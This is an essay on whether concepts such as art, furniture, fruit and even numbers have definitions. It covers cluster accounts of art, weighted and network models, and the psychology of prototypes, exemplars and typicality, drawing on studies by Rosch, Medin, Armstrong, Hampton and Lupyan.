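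In *But is it art?*, Law invents the word "fubbyloofer" for anything with at least three of the following: wheels, a steering wheel, an engine, lights, suspension and seats. This is a perfectly good definition, even though two fubbyloofers could share nothing on the list, if one had only the first three features and the other only the last three.

Longworth and Scarantino reply that Gaut's account, as he stated it, isn't equivalent to the long "or". He claims only that a work of art must meet at least one criterion, whereas the long "or" requires it to meet at least one whole combination that is enough. They think he should have made the stronger claim, and they build their own theory on it. They define art by its minimally sufficient sets, which are combinations that are enough but would stop being enough if you removed any one member. This makes the list much shorter. Ten criteria have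 1,024 combinations, but at most 252 of these can be minimally sufficient, because no minimally sufficient set can contain another. (252 is the number of ways to choose five things from ten.)

In *The Cluster Account of Art Defended* (2005), Gaut still holds that art is a cluster concept "and so cannot be defined". But Ito reports that in the same article Gaut grants Stecker's point that the account may be called a definition, since its list of criteria is finite, provided you add that the definition is highly disjunctive, meaning that it has many "or"s. Gaut had already said in 2000 that the label was a matter of words. The claim he cared about was that art has no set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, and Longworth and Scarantino agree with him about that.

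There are still three replies to the claim that the long "or" defines art.

One argument that the cluster is not a definition is that the list is open, since artists may make something that counts as art because of an eleventh criterion. This argument partly works, because a list written today may be wrong about future art, and a definition is supposed to hold for every possible case. But people can revise almost any word, including "bachelor", so openness doesn't distinguish art from concepts that have ordinary definitions. It also doesn't show that there is no correct list for the word as people use it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* (2007) adds that anyone who says the list is incomplete needs to give a principle for extending it.

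Another reply is that a definition that only joins items with "or" doesn't explain why they belong together. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley made up the word "flamp" for anything that is either a flower or a lamp. The word has an exact definition, but nobody would think that flamps are a kind of thing. The reply holds, but it also counts against Gaut, whose list doesn't explain this either. Davies thinks that the criteria are connected rather than arbitrary. If so, whatever connects them is more illuminating than the list, and it might be something that can't be seen in the works themselves, as Mandelbaum suggested.

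Aaron Meskin noticed an even worse problem with Gaut's account. If you add "made on a Thursday" to the ten criteria, all four of Gaut's claims remain true. Something that met all eleven would still be art, and being made on a Thursday wouldn't be necessary. Longworth and Scarantino solve this with their minimally sufficient sets, since you can always remove "made on a Thursday" from a combination without making it insufficient. But their solution doesn't help with flamps, because you can't remove either "flower" or "lamp".

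The last reply is that nobody follows the definition, so it can't be an account of our concept. Gaut said he was trying to model people's actual ability to apply the word "art". Fokt argues that nobody could inspect all those combinations. Even 252 is far more than anyone has in mind when they walk into a gallery. Law makes a similar point on Wittgenstein's behalf, that a formula would draw new boundaries around a word rather than reveal existing ones.

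I think this reply survives too, but only as a claim about the concept. Longworth and Scarantino ask what makes something art, which is a question about the category, and a correct definition using "or" could answer it even if nobody had ever thought of it. But you can define any finite category by listing its members, so the mere existence of a necessary and sufficient condition is almost no evidence of how people sort things.

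### Weights and a threshold

A weighted sum is much shorter than a list of combinations. Each feature has a numerical weight, and a thing belongs to the category if the weights of its features add up to at least some threshold *t*. Fubbyloofers fit this form, with a weight of 1 for each feature and a threshold of 3. Many prototype theories in psychology also have this form.

Weights can handle the cases above. If criteria 9 and 10 have a weight of 3, the other eight have a weight of 1, and the threshold is 7, the *Maestà* scores at least 10 and *Fountain* scores exactly 7, while the chair and the philosophy paper score 5. If the carpenter had made the same chair as a work of art, it would score 8 and count as art, which seems reasonable. But the weights work because they favor the two criteria that already use the word "art": belonging to an established art form and the intention to make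 art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this complaint about the ninth criterion even without weights.

For some categories, no weights work, which is why the network without a middle layer, described earlier, could not learn them. In the letter example, suppose that AB, BC, CD and DE are the only pairs in the category, and let *a*, *b*, *d* and *e* be the weights of A, B, D and E. AB and DE each reach the threshold *t*, so *a* + *b* + *d* + *e* ≥ 2*t*. But AD and BE each fall short of it, so the same total would also have to be less than 2*t*, which is impossible.

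The pattern is an ordinary one. Fish and chips is a classic pairing, and so is gin and tonic, but fish and gin or chips and tonic is not. However many points you give each item, the two good pairings together have the same total as the two bad ones. A weighted sum can't separate them because each feature adds the same amount whatever else is present, and here the combination of features matters.

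It is less clear whether art has this pattern. Showing that it does would require two works of art whose criteria could be swapped to make two things that aren't art. Still, it's plausible that the importance of some criteria depends on others. Originality seems to count for more in something its maker meant as art than in a philosophy paper, which gives Gaut a reason to distrust weights.

The long "or", "A and B, or B and C, or C and D, or D and E", correctly classifies all ten possible pairs of letters. A network with one layer of hidden units, the units between input and output, can implement it directly. Suppose each unit is either on or off, and there are four hidden units, one for each member pair. Each hidden unit receives a connection of weight 1 from each of its two letters and turns on only if the sum reaches 2. The output unit turns on if at least one hidden unit is on.

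| Item | Sum at AB unit | Sum at BC unit | Sum at CD unit | Sum at DE unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | on |
| DE | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | on |
| AD | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | off |
| BE | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | off |

AD gives some input to three of the hidden units, but not enough to turn any of them on. To also exclude longer items such as ABE, you can give each hidden unit a weight of −1 from every letter outside its pair. The AB unit then gets a total of only 1 from ABE and stays off.

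The same construction works for any finite list of combinations, with one hidden unit per combination. A network for Gaut's ten criteria would therefore need at most 252 hidden units, assuming that meeting an extra criterion never stops something from being art. A person chose every weight in this construction, but a network that learns its weights from examples may divide the computation among its hidden units quite differently, and those units needn't match the items in anybody's definition.

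### Everything resembles everything

The accounts so far rely on features that someone has already chosen. Another version of the family resemblance view skips this step and says that something is art if it resembles accepted works of art. Noël Carroll objected that an alien carburettor resembles Rodin's *Gates of Hell*, at least in being a material object. McGinn observes that if a category included everything that looks like someone who looks like Winston Churchill, it would include some breeds of dog and even clouds. Resemblance also leaves things out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Duchamp's *In Advance of the Broken Arm*, a snow shovel, looks more like other shovels than like any other work of art, so on this view either it isn't art or all shovels are.

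The problem is serious because, if all features count equally, any two things are exactly as similar as any other two. Suppose the only objects are a painting, a urinal, a chair and a carburettor, and membership of each possible group of them counts as a feature. There are 16 groups, counting the empty one. The painting and the urinal are together in exactly four, since each of the other two objects can be either in or out. So are the painting and the carburettor, and every other pair. The physicist Satosi Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it makes an ugly duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

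Using only sensible features isn't enough either. In the letter example, if any two items that share a letter are linked, AB links to BC, BC to CD and CD to DE, as they should, but AD and BE link to them too, and all ten pairs end up in one family. If two shared letters are required instead, each item ends up in a family of its own.

Amanpour and Ghojogh (2026) faced a similar choice in *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm*, which describes a program that sorts unlabelled data by chains of resemblance. The program scores how similar neighbouring points are, links those whose score reaches a threshold, and treats each connected chain as a family. On test points that form two spirals, a threshold of 0.70 produced six families, and 0.60 produced the correct two. The program can also set the threshold automatically by looking for families that are well separated and not too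 small, but Amanpour and Ghojogh chose those standards. They also had to choose how to measure similarity, for example by distance or by angle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this need for a choice as a dilemma. If you don't say in what respect things must resemble accepted works, everything is art, and if you do, you have given a definition. The first claim is right, but the second is hasty, because Gaut's ten criteria specify the respects but leave open which combinations are enough. Similarly, once we know that only the letters from A to E matter, each of the ten pairs may or may not be a member, which leaves 1,024 possible categories. Somebody still has to say which pairs are members, or give examples of members and non-members.

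Gaut selects his criteria by asking what ordinary judgement counts in favour of calling something art. This excludes arbitrary criteria, but Fokt argues that ordinary judgement changes with the period of the work. Kazimir Malevich's *Black Square* (1915) is art partly because it was so original. If someone had painted an identical square in the seventeenth century, Fokt thinks we probably wouldn't call it art, because we expect more skill and expressiveness from Baroque painting. Duccio gets credit for originality because he made the Virgin look more approachable than Byzantine painters had, but a modern painter who changed so little would get none.

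Gaut could include the period in the criteria, so that "original for the fourteenth century" and "original for the twentieth" are separate items. Fokt calculates that ten criteria for each of ten periods would give about 10³⁰ combinations to inspect. Or Gaut could use a different cluster for each period, but he would have to explain why the clusters differ. Fokt's explanation is that art served different purposes in different societies. Before the eighteenth century, for example, the Church and the nobility paid for most of it and didn't want much to change. If that is right, you need to know what people wanted from the works, as well as what the works are like, to find out which resemblances matter.

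## Furniture and fruit: experiments on typical and untypical members

Gaut drew up his criteria for art himself, but Rosch and Mervis asked 400 psychology students to list the attributes of things in six everyday categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing). They wanted to know whether the members of each category had anything in common, and whether family resemblance could explain why some members seem more typical than others.

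### Counting shared attributes

Each category had 20 items, ranked from most to least typical by earlier ratings. The furniture list began with chair and sofa and ended with vase and telephone. Each student received six items, one from each category, and had a minute and a half to write down the attributes of each. Two judges then deleted obviously false attributes. They also credited an item with any attribute that students had listed only for other items but that was obviously true of it too.

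To get an item's family resemblance score, you count how many items in the category have each of its attributes, and add up the counts. Here is a small example with five pieces of furniture and invented attributes:

| Item | Attributes, with the number of items that have each | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | has legs (3), you sit on it (3), wooden (2) | 8 |
| Sofa | has legs (3), you sit on it (3), soft (2) | 8 |
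| Table | has legs (3), wooden (2), flat top (1) | 6 |
| Cushion | you sit on it (3), soft (2), square (1) | 6 |
| Telephone | rings (1), has a dial (1), you talk into it (1) | 3 |

Every item here has three attributes, so the telephone scores lowest only because nothing else shares its attributes. In the real data, typical and untypical items also had about the same number of attributes, but the untypical items shared theirs with fewer other items.

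Rosch and Mervis ranked the 20 items in each category by this score and again by typicality, and the two rankings agreed closely. The correlation, which would be 1 if the rankings were identical, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, and was 0.88 for furniture. Adding the logarithms of the counts instead, which gives less weight to each extra item that shares an attribute, made little difference.

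Four of the categories had exactly one attribute that belonged to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Three of those four attributes also applied to many things outside the category. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit, but also of bread.

When Rosch and Mervis told people about this result, many felt sure that the members had plenty in common, even though they couldn't name an attribute without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis's explanation is that people think of the most typical members when they hear a category's name, and those members do share many attributes. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) had 2. For fruit the figures were 16 and 0. Rosch and Mervis didn't test whether people were thinking of the typical items, but the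 explanation is plausible, and it may also apply to people who hear "game" and think of chess and football.

A weakness of the method is that it finds only the attributes that people think of writing down in 90 seconds. It could easily miss a shared purpose of the kind Mandelbaum suggested for games. People make nearly everything on the furniture list in order to equip a room, but few would write that about a chair. (It wouldn't work as a definition anyway, since it also covers curtains and radiators.)

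### Neighbouring categories

Neighbouring categories keep war from counting as a game, and they also affect how typical a member of a category seems. Rosch and Mervis showed students 15 pictures of chairs and 15 of cars, and compared the attributes of each item with those of neighbouring categories. The more typical a chair was, the fewer attributes it shared with sofas, stools and cushions (a correlation of −0.67). More typical cars likewise shared fewer attributes with trucks, buses and motorcycles (−0.86).

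They couldn't run this test on furniture as a whole, because students gave no consistent answers about what a thing might be if it wasn't furniture. Instead, they asked another 400 students to name three categories for each item. The more typical a piece of furniture was, the more "furniture" dominated the other categories students named for it.

These results are all correlations in categories that people have known since childhood, so they don't show what causes what. To find out, Rosch and Mervis made up categories of letter strings. One consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, although the students saw each string's letters in scrambled order. No letter appears in all six strings. The two middle strings share the most letters with the rest and have a family resemblance score of 21, while the first and last score 15.

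Students learned to tell categories with this structure from others that shared no letters with them. They averaged 2.8 errors on the middle strings and 5.5 on the outermost ones. After practice, they also recognised the middle strings faster (560 milliseconds versus 692) and judged them to be better examples. None of these differences appeared in a control category where every string had the same score.

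Rosch and Mervis then taught the control category to new students, alongside a category that shared letters with some of its strings. Students now made an average of 12.6 errors on the strings that overlapped most with the other category and 7.1 on those that overlapped least. They also rated the overlapping strings as worse examples, even though these strings resembled the rest of their own category as much as before. Since nobody had seen these categories before the experiment, the pattern of shared letters must have made the difference.

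### Are bookends furniture?

Students rated how typical the items on the furniture list were, including chair and telephone, but didn't have to say whether each one was furniture. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked about membership directly. Thirty students answered yes or no to 540 pairs, such as "apple–fruit", and did so again in a later session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. For moderately typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, people changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time. The chapter also describes a study in which people just barely counted sinks as kitchen utensils and just barely excluded sponges.

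Hampton's S-shaped curve relating typicality to membership is based on these judgments. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998), an earlier analysis of the same data, counted an item as borderline if between 5% and 95% of people said it belonged. By that standard, 324 of the 482 items were borderline. The lists contained an unusual number of doubtful cases, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of ordinary things are borderline.

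McCloskey and Glucksberg conclude that everyday categories have no clear boundaries. Their stronger evidence is that people change their own answers, since disagreement between people could just mean that each person has a sharp boundary in a slightly different place. People might also change their answers because they don't know where a sharp boundary is, just as someone might guess differently on two occasions whether 349,231 is prime. But people who can't decide whether bookends are furniture usually know everything relevant about bookends, so it's hard to see what fact they could be missing.

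### Prototypes and exemplars

Typical items are easier to learn and recognise, but this doesn't show how people categorise. They might compare a new item with a prototype or with the exemplars they remember. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) gives an example in which the two methods lead to different answers.

Suppose items vary in colour, form, size and position, each with two possible values, written as 1 and 0. You have learned that 1111, 1110 and 0001 belong to category A, and that 0000, 0011 and 1100 belong to category B. Now you see 0101.

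On a simple prototype model, the prototype *P* has the commonest value on each dimension. That makes it 1111 for A and 0000 for B. The distance from an item *x* to a prototype is

*d*(*x*, *P*) = Σ *w*ₖ |*x*ₖ − *P*ₖ|

where *k* runs over the four dimensions and *w*ₖ is the weight of each. You put the item in the category with the nearer prototype. If every weight is 1, then 0101 is at distance 2 from both prototypes, and you can only guess.

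On Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model, you compare 0101 with all six remembered items. The similarity of two items starts at 1, and you multiply it by a number *s*ₖ between 0 and 1 for each dimension on which they differ. The probability of choosing A is the total similarity to the members of A, divided by the total similarity to everything you remember:

*p*(A) = *S*(A) / (*S*(A) + *S*(B))

If *s*ₖ is 0.3 for every dimension, the comparison goes as follows:

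| Remembered item | Category | Differences from 0101 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | A | 2 | 0.09 |
| 1110 | A | 3 | 0.027 |
| 0001 | A | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0000 | B | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0011 | B | 2 | 0.09 |
| 1100 | B | 2 | 0.09 |

The totals are 0.417 for A and 0.27 for B, so the probability of choosing A is 0.417/0.687, or about 61%. The new item differs from the members of each category by two dimensions on average. It still goes into A more often than not, because multiplication gives one close match more weight than several mediocre ones.

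Multiplication also lets one difference override many similarities. A mannequin looks like a person in most respects, but people don't judge it to be one. If *s*ₖ is close to 0 for being alive, the overall similarity is close to 0 however well the other features match.

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the model to dimensions that vary continuously, such as height. The version in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* defines the similarity of two items as *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between them. If *d* is the sum of the differences on each dimension, this gives the same multiplication rule, because *e* to the power of a sum is a product. If each difference adds 1.2 to *d*, 0101 again goes into A about 61% of the time.

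The six items are also a problem for the prototype model because 0001, a member of A, is closer to the prototype of B. Changing the weights can't put all six in the right categories, because the A members 1110 and 0001 together have one 1 in each position, and so do the B members 0011 and 1100. This is the same pattern as in the example of fish and chips and gin and tonic. A prototype theorist would have to add that people also memorise some individual items, as several had already proposed.

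Many experiments gave good reasons for keeping the idea of a prototype. People learned a set of distorted patterns and then saw the prototype, the pattern at the centre of the set, for the first time. They classified it about as well as the patterns they had studied, and better than other new patterns. After a few days, they had forgotten more about the studied patterns than about the prototype. These results suggest that people store a summary that outlasts their memory of the examples.

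Medin and Schaffer reply that an exemplar model predicts both results. The central pattern is usually very similar to several remembered members of its own category and to none of another. Medin and Schaffer represent forgetting by raising *s*ₖ, because forgetting makes memories less distinct. In their example, raising *s*ₖ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers expected accuracy on a new item, 1000, from about 91% to 69%, and accuracy on an old item, 0011, falls further.

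Testing the models against each other required items that were equally close to their prototypes but differed in how many near neighbours they had. In one experiment, the items to learn included the two prototypes. One had a near neighbour in its own category, and the other had one in the opposite category. The exemplar model predicts that the first will be easier to learn, while distance from the prototype gives no reason to expect a difference. Across four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, the exemplar model fitted the results better.

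This is good evidence that people use individual examples, at least when they have only a few to learn. The first experiment had six items, which is few enough to memorise, whereas people learn "furniture" from many more. The two accounts also overlap. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that a model with several prototypes for each category includes Medin and Schaffer's as a special case, in which every exemplar is its own prototype. People may well have one summary for dining chairs and another for armchairs, and also remember particular pieces, such as their grandmother's footstool.

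Rosch and Mervis's typicality results fit both prototype and exemplar models, since an item that shares many attributes with the rest of its category is close to the prototype and to many exemplars. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch treats typicality as a fact about people's judgments that any model has to explain, and holds that the prototype need not be a single thing in the mind.

### Sorting by one feature

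If family resemblance is a natural way to form categories, people should group things that way when asked to sort them. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson expected this result in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* (1987). They drew ten cartoon animals that differed in head shape, number of legs, markings and tail length, and asked people to sort them into two equal groups in a way that seemed natural.

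The animals were two opposite prototypes, coded 1111 and 0000, and the eight animals that differed from one of these in a single feature. Grouping each prototype with its four variants divides the animals by overall similarity better than sorting them by number of legs alone. In the first grouping, each animal has an average total of 9.6 matching features with the rest of its group and 6.4 with the other group. Sorting by legs gives 9.2 and 7.2. Nevertheless, every participant sorted by a single feature.

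Medin and colleagues tried several ways to get people to sort by family resemblance. They used six features instead of four, gave each animal its own details, told people to use all the properties, and replaced the animals with descriptions of personalities. People still almost never sorted that way. They did so fairly often only when the researchers supplied background knowledge that connected the features.

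One reply is that people learn "furniture" from others who already use the word, not by sorting a pile. In Rosch and Mervis's experiments, students learned categories with no letter common to all members once someone told them which answers were right. This seems to answer the objection about learning, but it is less convincing about where the categories came from. Somebody had to start grouping chairs with lamps before there was a word to learn, and on this evidence overall similarity wasn't enough to make them do it.

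### Whales, zebras and explanations

In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity doesn't explain why a category's members belong together. On their view, an item belongs to a category if it fits people's understanding of why its members are as they are. Hampton compares this to a doctor looking for the condition that best explains a patient's symptoms, rather than just counting how many match. Two things may even strike us as alike because we already put them in the same category.

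An experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips supports them. People read about a birdlike creature that came to look like an insect after exposure to hazardous chemicals. They judged it to be more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. If similarity determined membership, they should have judged it more likely to be an insect. In the judgments that Hampton analysed, people were also less willing to call whales, porpoises and seals fish than typicality ratings predicted, and more willing to call tomatoes and olives fruit.

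Hampton replies that strong exceptions like these made up only 36 of the 482 items, and that typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in how often people said that an item belonged to the category. Some exceptions also have other explanations. For example, people may have counted stoves and refrigerators as furniture less often than expected because they thought of them as appliances. He also points out that similarity needn't mean looking alike, because people can compare animals' parentage and insides too.

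His best evidence is that people often let appearances override deeper facts. He described an animal whose parents were both zebras but which, because of a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of people said it was really a zebra. Most people therefore either had no theory that parentage determines species or didn't apply it here.

I think Hampton is right that people combine deep and superficial features, and that a similarity model can include both. But Murphy and Medin also asked why people compare these features and ignore others, and a model that starts with a list of weighted features doesn't explain this. Medin and colleagues' sorting experiments also suggest that knowing how features are connected helps people see items as a group.

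### Words and mental summaries

Rosch and Mervis describe their study as an empirical confirmation of Wittgenstein's argument that a category doesn't need formal criteria. The attribute lists give his argument some support. He told his readers to look for a feature common to all games, and 400 students did something similar for furniture and fruit without finding much. The correlations with typicality don't add to this support, because Rosch and Mervis also found them for chairs and cars, and all chairs have many attributes in common.

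Wittgenstein's main claim, though, was that we can use and explain a word without a definition. He wasn't proposing that we do it by consulting a mental summary, as prototype models suggest. When he said that we explain "game" by giving examples, he was describing what a teacher says to a learner. Exemplar models describe what happens inside the learner afterwards, so they aren't necessarily closer to his view, though they may seem to be. Either kind of model could be correct whether or not he was right.

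McCloskey and Glucksberg come closer to testing Wittgenstein's claim, because they asked people whether a word applied. As he would have expected, their students gave unstable answers about whether bookends are furniture, even though they used the word without trouble outside the laboratory. In ordinary life the question would also have had a purpose. If you ask movers to take the furniture and they wonder about the bookends, you can tell them what you want without deciding whether bookends are furniture.

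## Odd numbers: typicality in categories that have a definition

Unlike furniture, odd numbers have a definition that most people learn at school. A whole number is odd if dividing it by two leaves a remainder of one. There are no borderline cases, and 3 is no more odd than 447. Ben-Yami's point is that typicality ratings alone can't show that a concept lacks a definition. This depends on whether people find some odd numbers more typical than others, which Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tested in *What some concepts might not be*.

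### Better and worse even numbers

Armstrong and colleagues took four categories from earlier research on prototypes (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and added four that have definitions: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure (a flat shape such as a triangle). "Female" is probably the most debatable of the added four, all of which Armstrong and colleagues call only "supposedly" well defined.

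Armstrong and colleagues first repeated an experiment that Rosch had published in 1973. Rosch's students rated fruits from 1, for the best examples, to 7. Laurence and Margolis give some of the averages: 1.3 for apple, 2.3 for plum, 4.7 for fig and 6.2 for olive. Armstrong and colleagues also got graded ratings for all eight of their categories. For instance, people rated 8 as a better example of an even number than 34.

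The second experiment measured how quickly people could confirm that something belonged to a category. Rosch had found that they were faster for typical members, which prototype theories explain easily. In one simple model, you compare an item's features with those of the category, add a point for each match, subtract one for each mismatch, and answer yes once the total is high enough. An apple reaches that total sooner than a pomegranate. On the classical view, both meet the same conditions for being a fruit, so it isn't clear why either should be quicker. But Armstrong and colleagues found the same pattern in the categories with definitions. People were quicker to confirm that 8 is an even number than that 34 is.

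When people rate 8 above 34 as an example of an even number, they aren't rating how far each number belongs to the category. In the third experiment, Armstrong and colleagues asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. Everyone said that even numbers were all-or-none, and many said the same of fruit. The same people then rated examples, and they still tended to rate 8 above 34.

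### What the ratings can't show

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a method that gives the same results for fruit and for geometric figures is "not revealing about the structure of concepts". Their argument is strong because nobody doubts that "even number" has a definition, or that people know it. If people give graded ratings to categories both with and without definitions, you can't use those ratings to determine whether a new category has one.

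Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, accepts this, although he has spent his career defending prototypes. One of his examples of a defined concept is the crime of receiving stolen goods. A jury must be sure that the accused had the property, that it was stolen, and that the accused knew it was stolen. Someone who buys a cheap television from the back of a van is a more typical case than a museum director who knowingly accepts a stolen vase, but the jury checks the same three conditions for both.

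So neither typicality ratings nor the speed with which people recognise typical members supports the claim that furniture or fruit has no definition. But the attribute lists, which don't depend on ratings, still support it. Rosch and Mervis found almost no attribute that belonged to all 20 items in a category and to little else. Their method could have found such an attribute, since students listing the attributes of 8, 34 and 798 would probably have written "divisible by two" for all of them.

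Hampton got a similar result in his doctoral research, when he interviewed people in depth about eight category terms, using seven different questions. Only half of the concepts had any feature that could serve as a necessary condition, and a necessary condition alone is not enough for a definition. People also couldn't tell which of the features they mentioned were defining. This is a reason not to infer too much from the participants who called fruit all-or-none. Hampton thinks people are generally too optimistic that common words have clear definitions.

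The unstable answers that McCloskey and Glucksberg collected are also unaffected, because they concern whether items belong to a category, not how typical they are. According to a textbook passage quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, people changed their minds about borderline items far more often than about the clearest ones, for which the rate was under 3%.

Even the timing results for defined and natural categories may be less alike than they look. *What some effects might not be* (Larochelle, Richard and Soulières, 2000) tested defined categories of different sizes, and only the larger ones produced differences in ratings and speed. How strongly people associated an item with the category explained the speeds better than typicality did. In a follow-up with large defined and natural categories, typicality had no reliable effect on speed in the defined categories once the researchers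 controlled for association and familiarity. In natural categories the results were the other way round.

People may therefore be quick to confirm that 8 is even because they have often met it as an example, and quick to confirm that an apple is a fruit because it resembles other fruit. If so, the timing results are again some evidence that people sort fruit by similarity. They still don't show that fruit has no definition, because people could recognise fruit by similarity even if botanists had an exact definition.

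### A core and a quick test

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a dual theory, such as the one Osherson and Smith proposed in 1981, might explain their results. On a dual theory, a concept has a core, which is a definition that settles what belongs, and an identification procedure, which uses typical features to recognise members quickly.

The core of "grandmother" and its identification procedure can give opposite results. The core is being the mother of a parent, while the identification procedure relies on features such as grey hair, glasses, and being kind to children. Laurence and Margolis point out that Tina Turner was a grandmother, though hardly a typical one, and a childless neighbour might have all the typical features. Grey hair is useful evidence because you can't see whether a stranger's children have children, but nobody thinks it *makes* someone a grandmother.

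This explains why the participants' answers seemed to conflict. They were using the core when they said that even numbers were all-or-none, and something else when they rated 8 above 34. It's hard to say what that was. Grey hair is a useful shortcut for recognizing a grandmother because you can't see whether someone has grandchildren. But the last digit of 34 is visible, and checking it is about as quick as checking anything else, so nobody needs a shortcut. For numbers, the strength of association that Larochelle and colleagues measured seems to explain the ratings better than an identification procedure does.

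A more serious problem is that many concepts don't seem to have a core. As Laurence and Margolis say, adding an identification procedure doesn't help if there was no definition to begin with. For "game" and "furniture", a dual theorist would have to assume that philosophers and psychologists have failed to find a core that exists. The experiments with even numbers give no reason to believe this, because they show only that a definition and graded ratings can exist together.

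The dual theorist can reply that people look beyond typical features even when they don't know a definition. Armstrong and colleagues mention three-legged, tame, toothless, albino tigers, which everyone agrees are still tigers. People can also misjudge what belongs to a category. Laurence and Margolis imagine Jane, who is walking nervously through the jungle and mistakes a vine for a snake. If seeming similar enough to a snake made something a snake, Jane would not have been mistaken.

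This is a good reason to want more than a list of visible features, but Jane doesn't need a definition in her head to supply the rest. She could look closer and see that the vine has no eyes or mouth, which would still be comparing features, only more of them. In other cases people rely on experts. Most of us know smallpox only by its symptoms, and we accept that a doctor could find those symptoms in someone who doesn't have the disease. But it's hard to think of anyone who could similarly tell us that bookends have been furniture all along.

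Armstrong and colleagues had their own doubts about the dual theory. They argued that lists of features, whether defining or typical, are too limited to describe concepts in general.

### Pet fish

Osherson and Smith's main argument against prototypes was about how concepts combine. People can understand a phrase they have never heard, such as "striped apple", so they must be able to work out its meaning from the meanings of its parts. It's easy to see how definitions combine, for example that an odd number over 100 is any number that is odd and over 100, but much less clear how prototypes do.

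One early proposal came from fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong to a set to any degree from 0 to 1. The degree to which something is both A and B is the lower of its two degrees. Suppose a goldfish is a pet to degree 0.5, because typical pets are furry and affectionate, and a fish to degree 0.7, because typical fish are grey and live in the wild. Under this rule, it is a pet fish to degree 0.5, even though goldfish are among the best examples of pet fish.

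The rule also gives the wrong result for contradictions. Laurence and Margolis take a striped apple that counts as an apple to degree 0.3, and therefore as not an apple to degree 0.7. The rule assigns degree 0.3 to its being both an apple and not an apple, when the answer should be 0.

The experiments with even numbers weaken the goldfish example, because the example treats typicality as degree of membership. A goldfish kept at home is certainly both a fish and a pet, so its degree of membership is 1 in each category and also 1 in "pet fish". But this doesn't explain where our idea of a typical pet fish comes from. If the meanings of "pet" and "fish" each include a prototype, we should be able to build the prototype of a pet fish from those two, yet neither is a small, orange animal that lives in a bowl.

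Smith, Osherson and two colleagues later offered a partial solution. In their model, "apple" has a slot for colour, with a number of votes for each value, say 20 for red and 10 for green. Adding "red" moves all 30 votes to red and makes colour count for more. For combinations such as "round fruit", the model's predictions correlated with people's typicality ratings at 0.70 on average. The model can't handle "wooden spoon", though, because wooden spoons are also larger than metal ones and people use them for cooking.

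Hampton replies that people pool the features of both concepts and then drop the ones that don't fit. From "fish" they get gills, swimming, living in oceans and being eaten with chips, and from "pet" they get having an owner, regular feeding and cuddliness. They drop oceans, chips and cuddliness because these don't apply to pet fish. They can then add features from what they know about actual pet fish. This would explain why a goldfish fits the combination better than it fits either concept alone.

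The account also explains some illogical answers that Hampton collected. In one group, 54% of people said that a lift is a vehicle, but in another group 82% said that it is a machine that is also a vehicle. For desk lamps, 80% said that they are furniture, while 74% of a different group called them household appliances that are *not* furniture. Half of the people he asked agreed that a mushroom is either a fruit or a vegetable, though only 10% called it a vegetable and nobody called it a fruit. People who were combining definitions, or sets of things, shouldn't answer like this. (Some of them may just have read "vehicle" more loosely after the word "machine".)

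The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that if we have to learn about pet fish from experience, the prototype works like an idiom, and idioms can't explain how we understand new phrases. Their example was pet fish that live in Armenia and have recently swallowed their owners. Nobody has encountered one, and Fodor and Lepore say nobody has a prototype for them either. Laurence and Margolis are less sure, because a fish that can swallow its owner must be large, which makes a shark a better example than a goldfish.

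Some phrases seem to have no prototype, such as Fodor's example "grandmothers most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists". We still understand the phrase, and a dual theorist can explain why. The definition of "grandmother" combines with the rest of the phrase even if typical features such as grey hair don't. This may be the best argument for definitional cores, but it works only for concepts that have a definition. People also understand "furniture that most dentists dislike", apparently without needing a definition of furniture.

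### Is 798 even?

On a dual theory, people who know a definition and have time to use it should get the right answer. A poll worker once failed to recognise 798 as even and sent a voter to the precinct for odd numbers. According to the Election Law Blog, an article mentioning this mistake inspired Gary Lupyan to test how well people tell odd and even numbers apart.

Lupyan's *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that educated adults routinely make mistakes like this. Some classed 798 as odd, and people often said that scalene triangles, whose sides all have different lengths, were not triangles. They made these errors with and without time pressure, and even when they could state the full definition. UW-Madison's *Even or odd* (2013) notes that almost all adults, including those in the study, understand that only the last digit decides whether a number is even.

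The errors were correlated with differences in typicality. A sizeable minority of people believed that 400 is more even than 798, and that an equilateral triangle is the "trianglest" of triangles. Minding the Brain (2013), a blog that summarises the results, adds that people judged numbers with more even digits to be more even, and older women with more grandchildren to be more grandmotherly. Armstrong and colleagues' participants all denied that evenness comes in degrees, so people's answers seem to depend on how you ask the question.

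A dual theorist could say that these people have the right core and just applied it carelessly, as someone who adds up a bill wrongly still knows what addition is. This is fair, since most people who called 798 odd would presumably have accepted a correction. But carelessness alone would produce as many mistakes about 400 as about 798. The 7 and the 9 seem to affect people's answers even though they know those digits don't matter.

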